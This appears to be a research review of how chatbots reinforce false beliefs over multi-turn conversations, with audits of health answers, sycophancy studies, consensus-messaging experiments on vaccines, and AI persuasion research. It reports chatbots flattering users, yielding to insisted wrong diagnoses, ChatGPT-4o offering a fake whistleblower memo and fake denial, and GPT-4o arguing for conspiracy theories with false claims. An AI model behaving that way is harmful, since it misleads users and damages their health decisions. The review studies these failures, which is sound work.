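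### One question and no other sources

The example conversation is too short for the model's catastrophic spiral. Six alarming facts in a row would raise a user's confidence from 50 percent to about 92 percent, and only turn 6 is about vaccines. To apply the model to the first five turns, someone would have to specify how much evidence a fact about drug company profits provides about vaccine safety, which Chandra and colleagues do not attempt.

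In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analysed a similar user who considers many possible answers instead of two. They also found that a rational user grows more confident without getting closer to the truth when the chatbot chooses examples to fit the user's current guess. They then tested this on 557 people, who tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In one version, the chatbot picked further examples that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and in another it showed random sets of even numbers.

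Of the people who saw random examples, 29.5 percent found the rule, compared with 8.4 percent of those who saw confirming ones. People who used an ordinary chatbot with no instructions about which examples to choose did no better, at 5.9 percent. Confidence rose slightly with both the confirming and the ordinary chatbot, and fell sharply with random examples. The experiment supports the central idea that true but selected examples can mislead real people. But it lasted about five minutes and used a rule about even numbers, which people have no strong feelings about, so it is weak evidence of how firmly a worried parent would hold on to a belief about autism.

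The simulated user also learns about vaccines only from the bot, while a real parent may hear from a doctor, a partner or the news. If half of what the parent learns comes from impartial sources, a bot with a 30 percent sycophancy rate has about the same effect as a bot with a 15 percent rate that is the only source. A rate of 15 percent is below the threshold at which a convinced user keeps drifting toward the falsehood. Friends and websites that share the user's suspicions would have the opposite effect.

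Even the model's impartial bot is a poor assistant, because it picks a headline at random and gives one child's allergic reaction the same weight as a study of vaccines and autism. A real assistant can explain how rare severe reactions are and how many studies have looked for a link with autism, which should change a rational user's mind far more than a single headline.

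## Do chatbots lead users toward false beliefs in practice?

Chatbots do sometimes reinforce false beliefs, but serious cases make up a small share of conversations, and the user usually held the belief already. Tests that ask one question at a time can miss the problem, because it often develops as a user keeps building on an idea. Research on longer conversations mostly covers delusions, diagnoses and extremism, with little on vaccines.

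### Single questions

The best-known recent audit of chatbots' health answers appeared in BMJ Open in April 2026. In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions about vaccines, cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Experts judged 49.6 percent of the answers problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. A problematic answer was one that could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it to ineffective treatment or harm. The experts rated 19.6 percent of the answers highly problematic.

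The study doesn't show that half of ordinary health answers are bad. According to the publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, and they accept that this may have exaggerated the problem. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 or so highly problematic answers, and questions with a fixed set of answers produced the rest. The open-ended results are closer to real use because few people ask chatbots multiple-choice questions.

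The chatbots did best on vaccines (−2.57) and worst on nutrition (+4.35) on the researchers' scale, where lower is better. If supplement questions resemble nutrition questions, a chatbot is more likely to give a poor answer at turn 1 of the example conversation than at turn 6. A designer worried about the early turns might then do more good by improving the magnesium answer than by adding a note about vaccines to it.

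In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots between 5 and 15 questions about each of nine conspiracy theories, trying to imitate a "casually curious" person who has heard a rumour and wants to know more. Some questions were neutral, such as who killed President Kennedy, and others were leading, such as why the CIA did it. The answers differed markedly between chatbots and between theories. Companies seemed to have built their strongest safeguards around answers that might look racist and around national traumas such as the September 11 attacks. None of the nine theories was about vaccines, and because the safeguards were so uneven, the results are a poor guide to how the same chatbots would have handled vaccine theories.

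Both audits tested products that companies have since replaced. FitzGerald and colleagues collected answers in late 2024 from models such as ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, Gemini Flash 1.5 and Grok-2 Mini, and the BMJ Open audit is only a few months more recent. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested four chatbots in March 2026 on 90 multiple-choice questions from a government website. Gemini answered 98 percent correctly and ChatGPT, the lowest scorer, 86 percent. Current chatbots can therefore answer most basic factual questions about vaccines correctly, though the multiple-choice format made chatbots look better in the earlier audit. The test also did not measure how chatbots respond to pressure from a user who is sure that vaccines cause autism.

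### Twenty turns with a simulated user

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each to see what happens when a user keeps talking to a chatbot. The AI model Kimi K2 played the user, starting from 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories (including one about vaccines), psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience. The researchers tried each opening on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the chat website and the API, which lets software send messages to a model directly. Nearly all automated tests use the API, but the public mostly uses the website. Research assistants copied every message in the website conversations across by hand.

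Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They scored each instance from 1 to 3 for strength. On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply, and it flattered the simulated user more often than it pushed back.

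API results were misleading for both products. ChatGPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, whereas ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API, so testers can't apply one standard correction. Results also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, a test of ChatGPT-5 through the API found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. When Kirgis and colleagues used the same openings in October, under the same model name, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful by a similar factor.

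On the website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often when averaged over a whole conversation, but their timing differed. ChatGPT-4o did so mostly near the start, with a peak at turn 4, while ChatGPT-5 did so more and more as the conversation went on. ChatGPT-5's pattern is better for a user who is growing more convinced, but ChatGPT-4o would probably have scored better on a test that stopped after six turns.

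In one of the vaccine conversations, the talk turned to cold storage, labels and barcodes. ChatGPT-4o told the simulated user that they were mapping a "structural blind spot" and offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vaccine vials. It then said the memo read like a real leak and offered to write a fake official denial to go with it. A safeguard that checked only for false statements about vaccines might have missed the memo, because ChatGPT-4o had presented it as a thought experiment.

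This evidence has several weaknesses. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. The researchers had not checked the simulated user against real conversations, and it sometimes behaved strangely. In one conversation it reported travelling in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital while apparently still typing, and ChatGPT-5 played along. The researchers also used temporary chats, which excluded any effect of stored memory. The vaccine conversations opened with a conspiracy theory, so they can't show how ChatGPT would have handled someone who reached that theory from herbal remedies.

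### Patients who won't take no for an answer

Medical researchers have studied repeated pressure with newer models and many more conversations. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient described symptoms from one of 1,391 cases, and the model being tested listed the five most likely diagnoses. The patient then insisted on a particular wrong diagnosis for three more turns without adding any new symptoms, so any move by the model toward that diagnosis was a response to the insistence.

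Across nine models, the patient's wrong diagnosis ended up at the top of the list of diagnoses in 23.2 percent of conversations, and in 32.1 percent when it was a plausible alternative to the right one. The two models ordinary users were most likely to encounter had the lowest rates, 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the patient insisted on a disease the researchers had made up, these two models accepted it 0 and 2.8 percent of the time, respectively.

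At least these two models seem to give in less when a belief is less plausible. That is mildly reassuring about turn 6, because there is extensive evidence against a link between vaccines and autism, and any current model was trained on a lot of it. The idea of a hidden insomnia cure in turn 5 is vaguer and harder to disprove, so an assistant may be more likely to go along with it.

The way the patient argued also affected how often models accepted the patient's diagnosis. They accepted it most often, 43 percent of the time, from a character who claimed to have a rare condition and a long history of dismissal by doctors. The Dutch mother who turned to a homeopath after her GP brushed off her daughter's illnesses could truthfully have told a chatbot much the same thing.

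Models often changed their leading diagnosis without adopting the patient's. When the patient held a plausible wrong belief, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 percent of conversations but switched to the patient's choice in only 15.7 percent. A patient who expressed only mild doubt, without naming a disease, prompted a change more often than most of the patients who named one, so disagreement itself seems to make the models change their answers. An assistant at turn 6 could fail in the same way, by retreating from "vaccines don't cause autism" to "scientists are still debating it" without endorsing the user's claim.

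Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested a different kind of pressure, in which each turn brings a new wrong idea. The model first chose between the right answer to a medical question and one wrong answer. Every later turn offered another wrong answer, and the model could keep its choice or switch. Once it had switched, the researchers counted the question as lost. If the chance of switching at each turn is s, the share of right answers that survive t turns is

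(1 − s)^t

With a 5 percent chance per turn, only about 60 percent would remain after ten turns. The real chance varies from turn to turn, but a small weakness can still add up. The effect may add up less when a user repeats the same wrong idea. In the diagnosis study by Manoranjan and colleagues, most of the changes had happened by the first time the patient pushed back.

On questions from the American medical licensing exam, the 17 models ended up 16.4 percentage points less accurate on average than when they were given all the options together. The average loss rose to 32.4 points when the researchers removed the right answer, so that the model had to keep replying "none of the above". On a set of difficult published cases, GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 points when it had to stick with a right answer, but 29.5 when it had to stick with "none of the above".

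That second task resembles a conversation with a parent who wants to know what caused a child's autism and suggests a vaccine, then an ingredient, then the number of shots given at once. The assistant has to reject each suggestion without a definite cause to offer instead. Guo and colleagues used exam questions. A model has much more evidence to rely on when the subject is vaccine myths, so their figures probably exaggerate the risk in that conversation.

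### What real conversations show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Stanford-led study, analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users who reported psychological harm, using a language model for most of the labelling. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages, and the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent of theirs. The paper reports signs of sycophancy in more than 70 percent of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80 percent in another. Both figures include replies that summarise what the user just said, which many people would consider good listening.

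These users were far from typical. Many came from a support group, others had appeared in news stories, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. Where they could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. The most common subjects were invented scientific theories and sentient AI, each in nine logs. Even in the worst cases, the idea tends to come from the user. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), a summary from the university's AI institute, describes a typical sequence in which the person puts forward an unusual or paranoid idea and the chatbot affirms it and helps build on it.

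The subject of a conversation may also be a poor warning sign. In the logs, the rest of a conversation was on average more than twice as long after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. This is a correlation, and the most absorbed users may be the ones who say such things. But a safeguard that looked only for risky topics would miss this pattern.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on how often conversations go wrong. Researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and a research group called ACS analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models check the conversations for three risks: that a conversation could distort the user's view of reality, that the user was handing over moral judgements, and that the user was handing over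 personal decisions.

| What the models looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted view | 0.048% |
| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, in relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| The same, in software development | under 1% |

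A severe risk to the user's view of reality, such as Claude confirming a delusion or making up information, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. That is rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. The 5 percent figure for healthcare and wellness includes people who let Claude make their decisions for them, so the share of health conversations with a moderate or severe risk of false belief must be lower. Sharma and colleagues don't say how many of those involved vaccines.

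Claude's most common problem was validating something the user already believed; it seldom invented the falsehoods. In most of the conversations with at least a moderate risk to the user's view of reality, that risk grew as the conversation went on. That increase is the closest thing to evidence of drift in ordinary chatbot use. But the researchers traced how risk changed only in conversations that had already gone wrong, so the result doesn't show how many conversations with a similar start ended harmlessly.

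The users who adopted distorted views came to believe, for example, that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, or that they had uncovered a vast property fraud. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. None of the examples involve vaccines. Most of these users never expressed regret. The 0.048 percent figure is probably too low, because it leaves out anyone who changed their mind after closing the chat.

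The study's rates are also less certain because they come from one company's chatbot over a single week, and because Anthropic was studying its own product. The classifier was within one severity level of human raters more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient standard when there are only four levels, from none to severe. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average, so asking users whether they liked an answer would be a bad way to find the problem.

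Sharma and colleagues could also see only one conversation at a time. If someone asked about magnesium in March and said in May that vaccines cause autism, the researchers would have seen two unrelated chats.

### The missing study

A search found no research that follows users from wellness topics to anti-vaccine claims in chatbot conversations, though some may exist. The nearest study, *Ask or Answer* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to decide whether to correct a false health claim at once or ask the user a question first. Its users are simulated and have already encountered the false claim when the conversation starts, the point reached at turn 6 of the example.

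People talk to chatbots about both wellness and vaccines. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health questions in large collections of chatbot conversations, found people asking about the necessity and harms of vaccines. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) recorded people changing subject partway through. One person asked what the Prevnar vaccine protects against and then whether type 2 diabetes can be reversed. The second question often leads to advice about diet, but there is no sign that any belief changed. A study that counted only changes of subject would wrongly count this as a gateway effect.

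Researchers could learn how assistants respond along the suspected route without waiting for real users to take it. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) provide a possible design in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a July report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They tested ten chatbots on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, using simulated users at three phases of radicalisation. Two analysts, working separately, opened with the same two prompts and then improvised within a loose script, using up to ten prompts per conversation. The report does not cover vaccines, but its phases have rough equivalents in the example.

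| Phase | User in the extremism tests | Possible vaccine version |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | Curious or aggrieved, with no extremist views yet | Asks about herbs and drug company profits (turns 2 and 3) |
| Reinforcement | Already holds extremist or conspiracist views | Says that vaccines cause autism (turn 6) |
| Behavioural escalation | Wants to act on those views | Asks for help putting off a child's shots |

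Across the 1,800 responses, risk hardly differed between the phases, so the chatbots did not become much more careful as the user became more extreme. Within a conversation, the mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may come from the method, because the analysts were supposed to press harder wherever a chatbot showed a weakness. Dukić and colleagues also tested each phase in a separate conversation. A vaccine version of the test would have to run all the phases in one conversation, because a chatbot may respond differently to the autism claim after ten turns of agreeing about herbs and drug companies than it would if the claim came first.

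A simulation still can't show whether people who ask about wellness go on to make anti-vaccine claims. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, points out that existing collections of general chats don't cover the long conversations and emotional dynamics found among vulnerable users. For wellness and vaccines, researchers would need at least the following:

1. They would need a group of people whose earliest recorded questions are about wellness, and, for comparison, a similar group who started with something else, such as recipes or travel.
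2. They would need each person's conversations over several months, along with any notes the assistant had stored about them.
3. They would have to label every message about vaccines as a question, a worry or a false claim, and record who raised the subject and how the assistant had replied up to that point.
4. They would need surveys of the same people's vaccine beliefs before and after, because a chat log shows only when someone first mentioned a belief.

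The groups would also have to be large. Suppose one in a thousand people in the comparison group makes an anti-vaccine claim during the study, and two in a thousand wellness users do. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Few organisations other than AI companies have records on that scale. The Stanford-led team asks companies to give independent researchers anonymised data, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm.

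Even a difference that large could exist because distrustful people are more interested in wellness to begin with. To test whether the assistant contributes, a company could randomly give some wellness users a version that challenges false claims more readily, then compare the two groups' final survey answers.

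## Does stating the medical consensus change vaccine beliefs?

Telling people that medical scientists agree vaccines are safe usually raises their estimate of how many scientists agree. Whether it changes what they think of vaccines is much less certain. A field experiment in Czechia found a lasting rise in COVID vaccination, but several experiments elsewhere found no change in vaccine attitudes. Most research on this subject uses the gateway belief model, in which the gateway is a person's estimate of scientific agreement.

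### How the model works

In the model's first stage, a message such as "90 percent of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe" raises someone's estimate of how many scientists agree. In the second, the higher estimate changes what the person believes and how much they worry, which in turn affects their support for action. The message is meant to increase worry about climate change but reduce worry about vaccines. The model's developers expect the later changes to be smaller than the first.

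Kerr and van der Linden (2021), in *Communicating expert consensus increases personal support for COVID-19 mitigation policies*, explain the effect by two rules of thumb, that experts can be trusted and that a view most of them share is probably right. A parent without time to read vaccine studies can use expert agreement as a summary of them.

Researchers test the chain with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through the steps in between. Kerr and van der Linden used it on survey data from 7,206 people in five countries early in the pandemic. They asked whether COVID-19 was an international emergency and whether non-essential workers should have to stay at home. Each figure below is how many standard deviations the second variable differs by when the first differs by one standard deviation.

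| Link | Size |
|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement → own belief | 0.50 |
| Estimate of scientific agreement → worry | 0.19 |
| Own belief → worry | 0.38 |
| Own belief → support for the policy | 0.29 |
| Worry → support for the policy | 0.15 |

To find the indirect effect, the analyst multiplies the links along each route from the estimate to support, then adds the routes:

(0.50 × 0.29) + (0.19 × 0.15) + (0.50 × 0.38 × 0.15) ≈ 0.20

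This calculation assumes that people's estimates of the scientific consensus influence their own views. But someone who already worried about COVID may have assumed that scientists did too. Experiments solve only part of the problem, because researchers randomly assign the message but not the estimates. The people who raise their estimates most may be those readiest to change their minds about everything, or the message may affect belief in some other way.

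A mediation analysis can therefore show that results fit the chain without showing that each link is causal. The total effect, the difference in final beliefs between people who saw the message and people who did not, takes fewer assumptions to estimate. It also matters most to someone designing an assistant.

### The 2015 vaccine experiment

In June 2015, van der Linden and colleagues tested the model on vaccines with 206 Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Of these, 163 saw a pie chart showing that 90 percent of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe, that 90 percent agree all parents should be required to vaccinate, or both. The other 43 saw no message. The three versions had similar effects on participants' estimates of scientific agreement, so the researchers combined the three groups.

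| Measure | No message (43 people) | Message (163 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of medical scientists who agree vaccines are safe | 83.9% | 89.8% |
| Belief that there is scientific evidence of a vaccine-autism link (1–7) | 3.07 | 2.15 |
| Concern about vaccine risks (1–7) | 3.51 | 2.93 |
| Support for vaccines (1–7) | 5.66 | 6.21 |

The fall of almost a full point in the autism belief depends on the answers of the 43 people in the control group. The researchers asked about vaccines only after the message, so they couldn't check whether the control group had been more suspicious to begin with. If five of the 43 had strongly disagreed with the autism statement instead of strongly agreeing, the control average would have been 0.7 points lower, and three quarters of the difference would have disappeared. The published standard errors are compatible with a true difference of about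 0.2 to 1.6 points. The paper reports all four differences as significant at the 1 percent level, but by its standard errors the fall in concern isn't significant even at the usual 5 percent level.

Belief that vaccines cause autism also changed nearly as much as the estimate of scientific agreement (0.55 standard deviations compared with 0.60), although the model predicts smaller changes later in the chain. This may be partly because participants rated the statement that "there is scientific evidence for a causal link", which is close to asking them again what scientists think.

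### What the larger studies add

van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, combined 43 experiments. On average, one message raised estimates of agreement by 0.55 standard deviations but moved people's own beliefs by only 0.12. On the autism question from 2015, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would be about 0.2 points, less than a quarter of what that experiment found.

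Only two of the 43 experiments behind this average concerned vaccination, while 33 concerned climate change and eight genetically modified food. The effects for climate change and genetically modified food were similar. For vaccines, the estimated effect on belief was 0.10, with a margin of error from about −1.9 to +2.1, which is too wide to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pooled tests of the whole chain and found effects at every step, including support for public action. All nine of its studies (12,975 participants in total) were about climate change. The "gateway (mis)belief" study of misinformation by Logemann and colleagues was also about climate change, and some of the direct effects they found didn't match the original model's.

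### The dispute over the model

The best-known critique, *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (Kahan, 2017), reanalysed the original climate experiment. People who had seen the message scored only 1.3 points higher than the control group on a 100-point scale of belief that climate change is happening, and 2.5 points higher on support for action. Either difference could easily have been chance. The published model had estimated the message's effect only on people's estimates of scientific agreement, and Kahan argued that the later links were ordinary correlations. Nearly a third of the people who had just read "97 percent" gave exactly 97 as their own estimate, so some may have been repeating what they thought the researchers wanted.

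Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach argued in reply, in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, that a message can change one belief that then changes others, even when its total effect is too small to detect. They also wrote that Kahan should have compared how much each person's answers changed, not only their final answers. By that measure, the message significantly shifted worry about climate change and belief that humans cause it, but not support for action.

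Their stronger answer was a new experiment with 6,301 Americans, about half of them in the control group. Estimates of agreement rose by 16.8 points among people who saw the message and by 0.6 among those who did not. Every later measure also showed a statistically significant change in the predicted direction, but the changes were small. On a seven-point scale, support for action rose by 0.11 points with the message and 0.03 without it.

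A later study, *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, addressed the worry about repetition. It found that the message corrected people's estimates even assuming that every answer at or near 97 came from memory or a wish to please the researchers.

The larger experiment is good evidence that consensus messages have some effect on climate attitudes. But it randomised only the message, so Kahan's point about the later links still applies. The later effects also don't always appear. When Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) put a consensus statement in a news article, readers raised their estimates of scientific agreement but did not change their other climate attitudes.

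### Newer vaccine experiments

*Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, by Czarnek and Kossowska, reports one survey and two experiments in Poland. In the survey, people who thought more scientists considered COVID vaccines safe worried much less about them, with a correlation of −0.70. In the experiments, with 612 and 1,051 people, some participants read that 97 percent of medical scientists consider the vaccines safe, while a control group read that 97 percent agree on the benefits of brushing one's teeth. The vaccine message raised estimates of how many scientists consider the vaccines safe by 9 or 10 points, and much of the rise remained a week later in the experiment that included a follow-up. The message had no consistent effect on attitudes to the vaccines and no effect on intentions to get one. People who like vaccines may assume that scientists agree with them, which would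 explain the strong correlation.

The second Polish experiment also shows how a mediation analysis can mislead. The message had no significant effect on attitudes or intentions among people questioned only afterwards, yet the mediation model showed an indirect effect through perceived agreement. The message had raised people's estimates of agreement, and people with high estimates tend to favour vaccines anyway, so multiplying the two links gives a positive result. When the researchers questioned people both before and after the message and analysed the changes, the indirect effect was no longer significant. The 2015 vaccine experiment also questioned people only after the message.

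Lyons reports similar results from Spain, where preregistered experiments with 5,087 people tested several versions of the message. None changed beliefs about vaccines, although the messages did persuade people that genetically modified organisms are safe.

Białek, Meyers and colleagues (2023) did find an effect on vaccine sceptics in *COVID-19 vaccine skeptics are persuaded by pro-vaccine expert consensus messaging*. They collected their data in July, soon after the vaccines became widely available. Czarnek and Kossowska, whose experiments came months later, suggest that such messages work better before people have made up their minds. If so, the autism claim is a difficult case, because the controversy is decades old. But a parent may be new to it, like the Dutch parents who started reading about vaccines when they were expecting a baby.

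### Doctors' views in Czechia

The strongest evidence that a consensus message can change behaviour comes from *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022). The researchers surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors in February 2021 and found that 89 percent trusted the approved vaccines and 90 percent had been vaccinated or intended to be. In a sample of 2,101 adults from the public, about nine in ten underestimated doctors’ support, and the most common guess was 50 percent.

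The following month, the researchers showed half of the sample charts of the doctors' answers, including whether they would recommend the vaccine to patients. Two weeks later, this group's estimates were 5 or 6 points higher than the control group's. From July, when every adult could get a shot, until the study ended in November, people who had seen the charts were about 4 percentage points more likely to have been vaccinated. Since 70 to 75 percent of the control group had been vaccinated, the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by roughly a seventh. Checks against a second company's survey and official vaccination certificates gave no sign that people were falsely claiming to be vaccinated.

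Higher estimates of agreement alone can't easily explain the result, because the Polish message raised estimates by at least as much and had no measurable effect on intentions. The Czech charts also showed what doctors were choosing for themselves, and they were shown when most people had yet to decide. Either difference could have mattered, but no experiment has tested them separately.

The effect seemed to come from people who had underestimated doctors' support, though Bartoš and colleagues treat that finding as tentative. The same approach may therefore have a limited effect on beliefs about established childhood vaccines. In 2015, Americans who saw no message already guessed that 84 percent of medical scientists considered vaccines safe, which left little to correct.

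### People who distrust medicine

A consensus message depends on the listener thinking that scientists' agreement is good evidence. For a rational listener,

new odds that vaccines are safe = old odds × (chance that scientists would agree if vaccines were safe ÷ chance that they would agree if vaccines were harmful)

Someone might start at even odds that vaccines are safe, and think scientists are ten times as likely to agree that they are safe if that is true. Learning that scientists agree then moves that person to odds of 10 to 1. But the user at turn 5 believes that companies and regulators are working together to hide a cure, and may expect scientists to call vaccines safe whether or not they are. If so, the message doesn't change the user's belief about safety, even if the user accepts that nearly all scientists agree, because that agreement is equally likely either way.

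The Polish experiments are compatible with this. People with little trust in scientists raised their estimates of the medical consensus more than trusting people did, by about 16 points compared with 7 in one comparison, because they started lower. Their attitudes to the vaccines didn't become more favourable. They were also more likely to feel annoyed or pressured by the message, though it didn't turn them further against vaccines. But attitudes didn't change among trusting people either, so the experiments can't show that distrust was the reason.

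Climate research is more encouraging. In the experiment with 6,301 Americans, described more fully in *The gateway belief model* (2019), conservatives and people who disbelieved in climate change were more likely than others to move toward the consensus. This result may not apply to turn 5, because doubting climate change is different from believing that scientists are part of a cover-up. A user who suspects a cover-up might be persuaded more by the share of doctors who vaccinate their own children than by the share who say vaccines are safe, because the first is harder to dismiss as something doctors were paid to say. That is a guess based on the Czech charts, and an assistant would need a real survey to cite.

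### When a government agency disagrees

In the United States, scientists and the government no longer say the same thing about vaccines. The CDC changed its position on vaccines and autism on 19 November 2025, according to Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026). The agency revised its website again in July 2026, but according to Funk's *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (2026), the site still included the statement that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. In August, Seitz and Armour reported that the administration was working to carry out a presidential order changing childhood vaccines.

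The CDC's new wording seems to affect readers. In an experiment described by the University of Copenhagen (2026), nearly 3,000 Americans read either the old CDC statement, which said there was no link, or the new one, which said a link could not be ruled out. The experiment also had a control group. People who read the new version considered vaccines riskier and were less willing to get vaccinated themselves.

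A user at turn 6 can therefore quote a government website against the assistant. The Polish and Czech experiments and the 2015 American one took place before the CDC changed its position, so they don't show how well a consensus message works against the new position. Van der Linden and colleagues cite climate studies in which competing claims cancelled out a consensus message, and others in which warning people about such claims in advance helped protect it. An assistant would probably do better to mention the CDC's wording before the user does. It could explain that the agency changed its statement and that the health secretary's research has not produced evidence of a link.

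The assistant should also be careful with numbers. The 90 percent in the 2015 message came from surveys published in 2008 and 2015, and it referred to vaccine safety, not specifically to autism. Without a recent survey that asked whether vaccines cause autism, it is more accurate to say that the great majority of scientists who study vaccines reject a link between the two.

### What an assistant can take from the model

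The gateway belief model is a reason to add a sentence about scientific agreement to the correction at turn 6. The sentence is true, takes seconds to read and has not backfired in the vaccine experiments, so it is worth including even if its effect is small. It shouldn't be the whole answer, since a parent who doubts the scientists will want to know what the studies found. Researchers have tested longer, personalised conversations with AI separately.

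The model covers only one issue at a time, so it isn't a reason to bring up vaccines sooner. Kerr and van der Linden note that researchers have applied it to vitamin supplements, so an assistant could reasonably tell the user at turn 1 what researchers agree on regarding magnesium. That would be part of a good answer about magnesium, but the model doesn't predict that it would affect the user's view of vaccines five turns later.

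An assistant could instead state the vaccine consensus before the user makes any false claim. In the closest test of this idea, the preregistered experiment *Expert consensus messaging as a lever*, people received a consensus message before they saw misinformation about vaccination. In the full sample, the message did not make the misinformation less convincing or increase people's intention to get vaccinated. The expected pattern appeared only in an unplanned analysis of participants who had correctly answered a manipulation-check question.

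## Can a conversation with an AI change vaccine and conspiracy beliefs?

Talking with an AI model for less than ten minutes can noticeably weaken a person's belief in a conspiracy theory, but a model that argues for the theory can strengthen the belief by about as much. Vaccine chatbots often make parents say they are more likely to vaccinate, but the evidence that more children then get vaccinated is limited and mixed.

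### Arguing against a theory

Most of this research builds on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a paper in *Science*. In its experiment, American volunteers described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to that evidence. A control group talked to the model about a neutral subject, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

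On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in one study and 12.3 points more in a second. In the first study, the drop lasted at least two months. Right after the conversation, 27 percent of the people whose theory the model had argued against rated it below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group, so nearly three quarters of the first group still rated it at 50 or above.

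About 1 percent of participants named a theory that is true, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. The conversations did not reduce belief in these theories, although the researchers had told the model to argue against them too. This group was tiny, but the result is relevant to turn 4 of the example conversation, where the user's complaint about hidden trial results is true of some companies.

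The preprint *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* reports that chatbots can also weaken conspiracy beliefs about health, even though people know they are talking to an AI.

### Arguing for a theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can use the same persuasive ability to mislead. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The researchers kept only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, so they were probably closer to a wavering user at turn 5 than to a convinced one at turn 6.

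The second study used GPT-4o with its usual safeguards and a prompt that allowed it to lie. The third used the same model with a prompt to make only accurate and truthful arguments. An automated fact-checker then rated the model's claims.

| | Ordinary GPT-4o | GPT-4o told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
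| False claims when it argued for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when it argued against the theory | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The usual safeguards did almost nothing. GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy theory in 97 percent of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. A short instruction to be accurate reduced the harm by roughly two thirds and had little effect on the model's ability to correct people. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported that with this instruction GPT-4o declined to argue for the theory about 15 percent of the time. In many of those conversations, it began by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it set out the facts.

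The remaining rise of 4.6 points seems to come largely from true statements that the model chose or framed misleadingly. The truthful but sycophantic bot in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues misled its users in a similar way. An instruction to be accurate is therefore useful, but an assistant can follow it and still tell a worried parent only about the allergic reactions.

The researchers again found no consistent advantage for the truth when they tested several other leading models. GPT-5.2 was the exception, and almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Developers therefore can't assume that their model behaves like the one in someone else's experiment.

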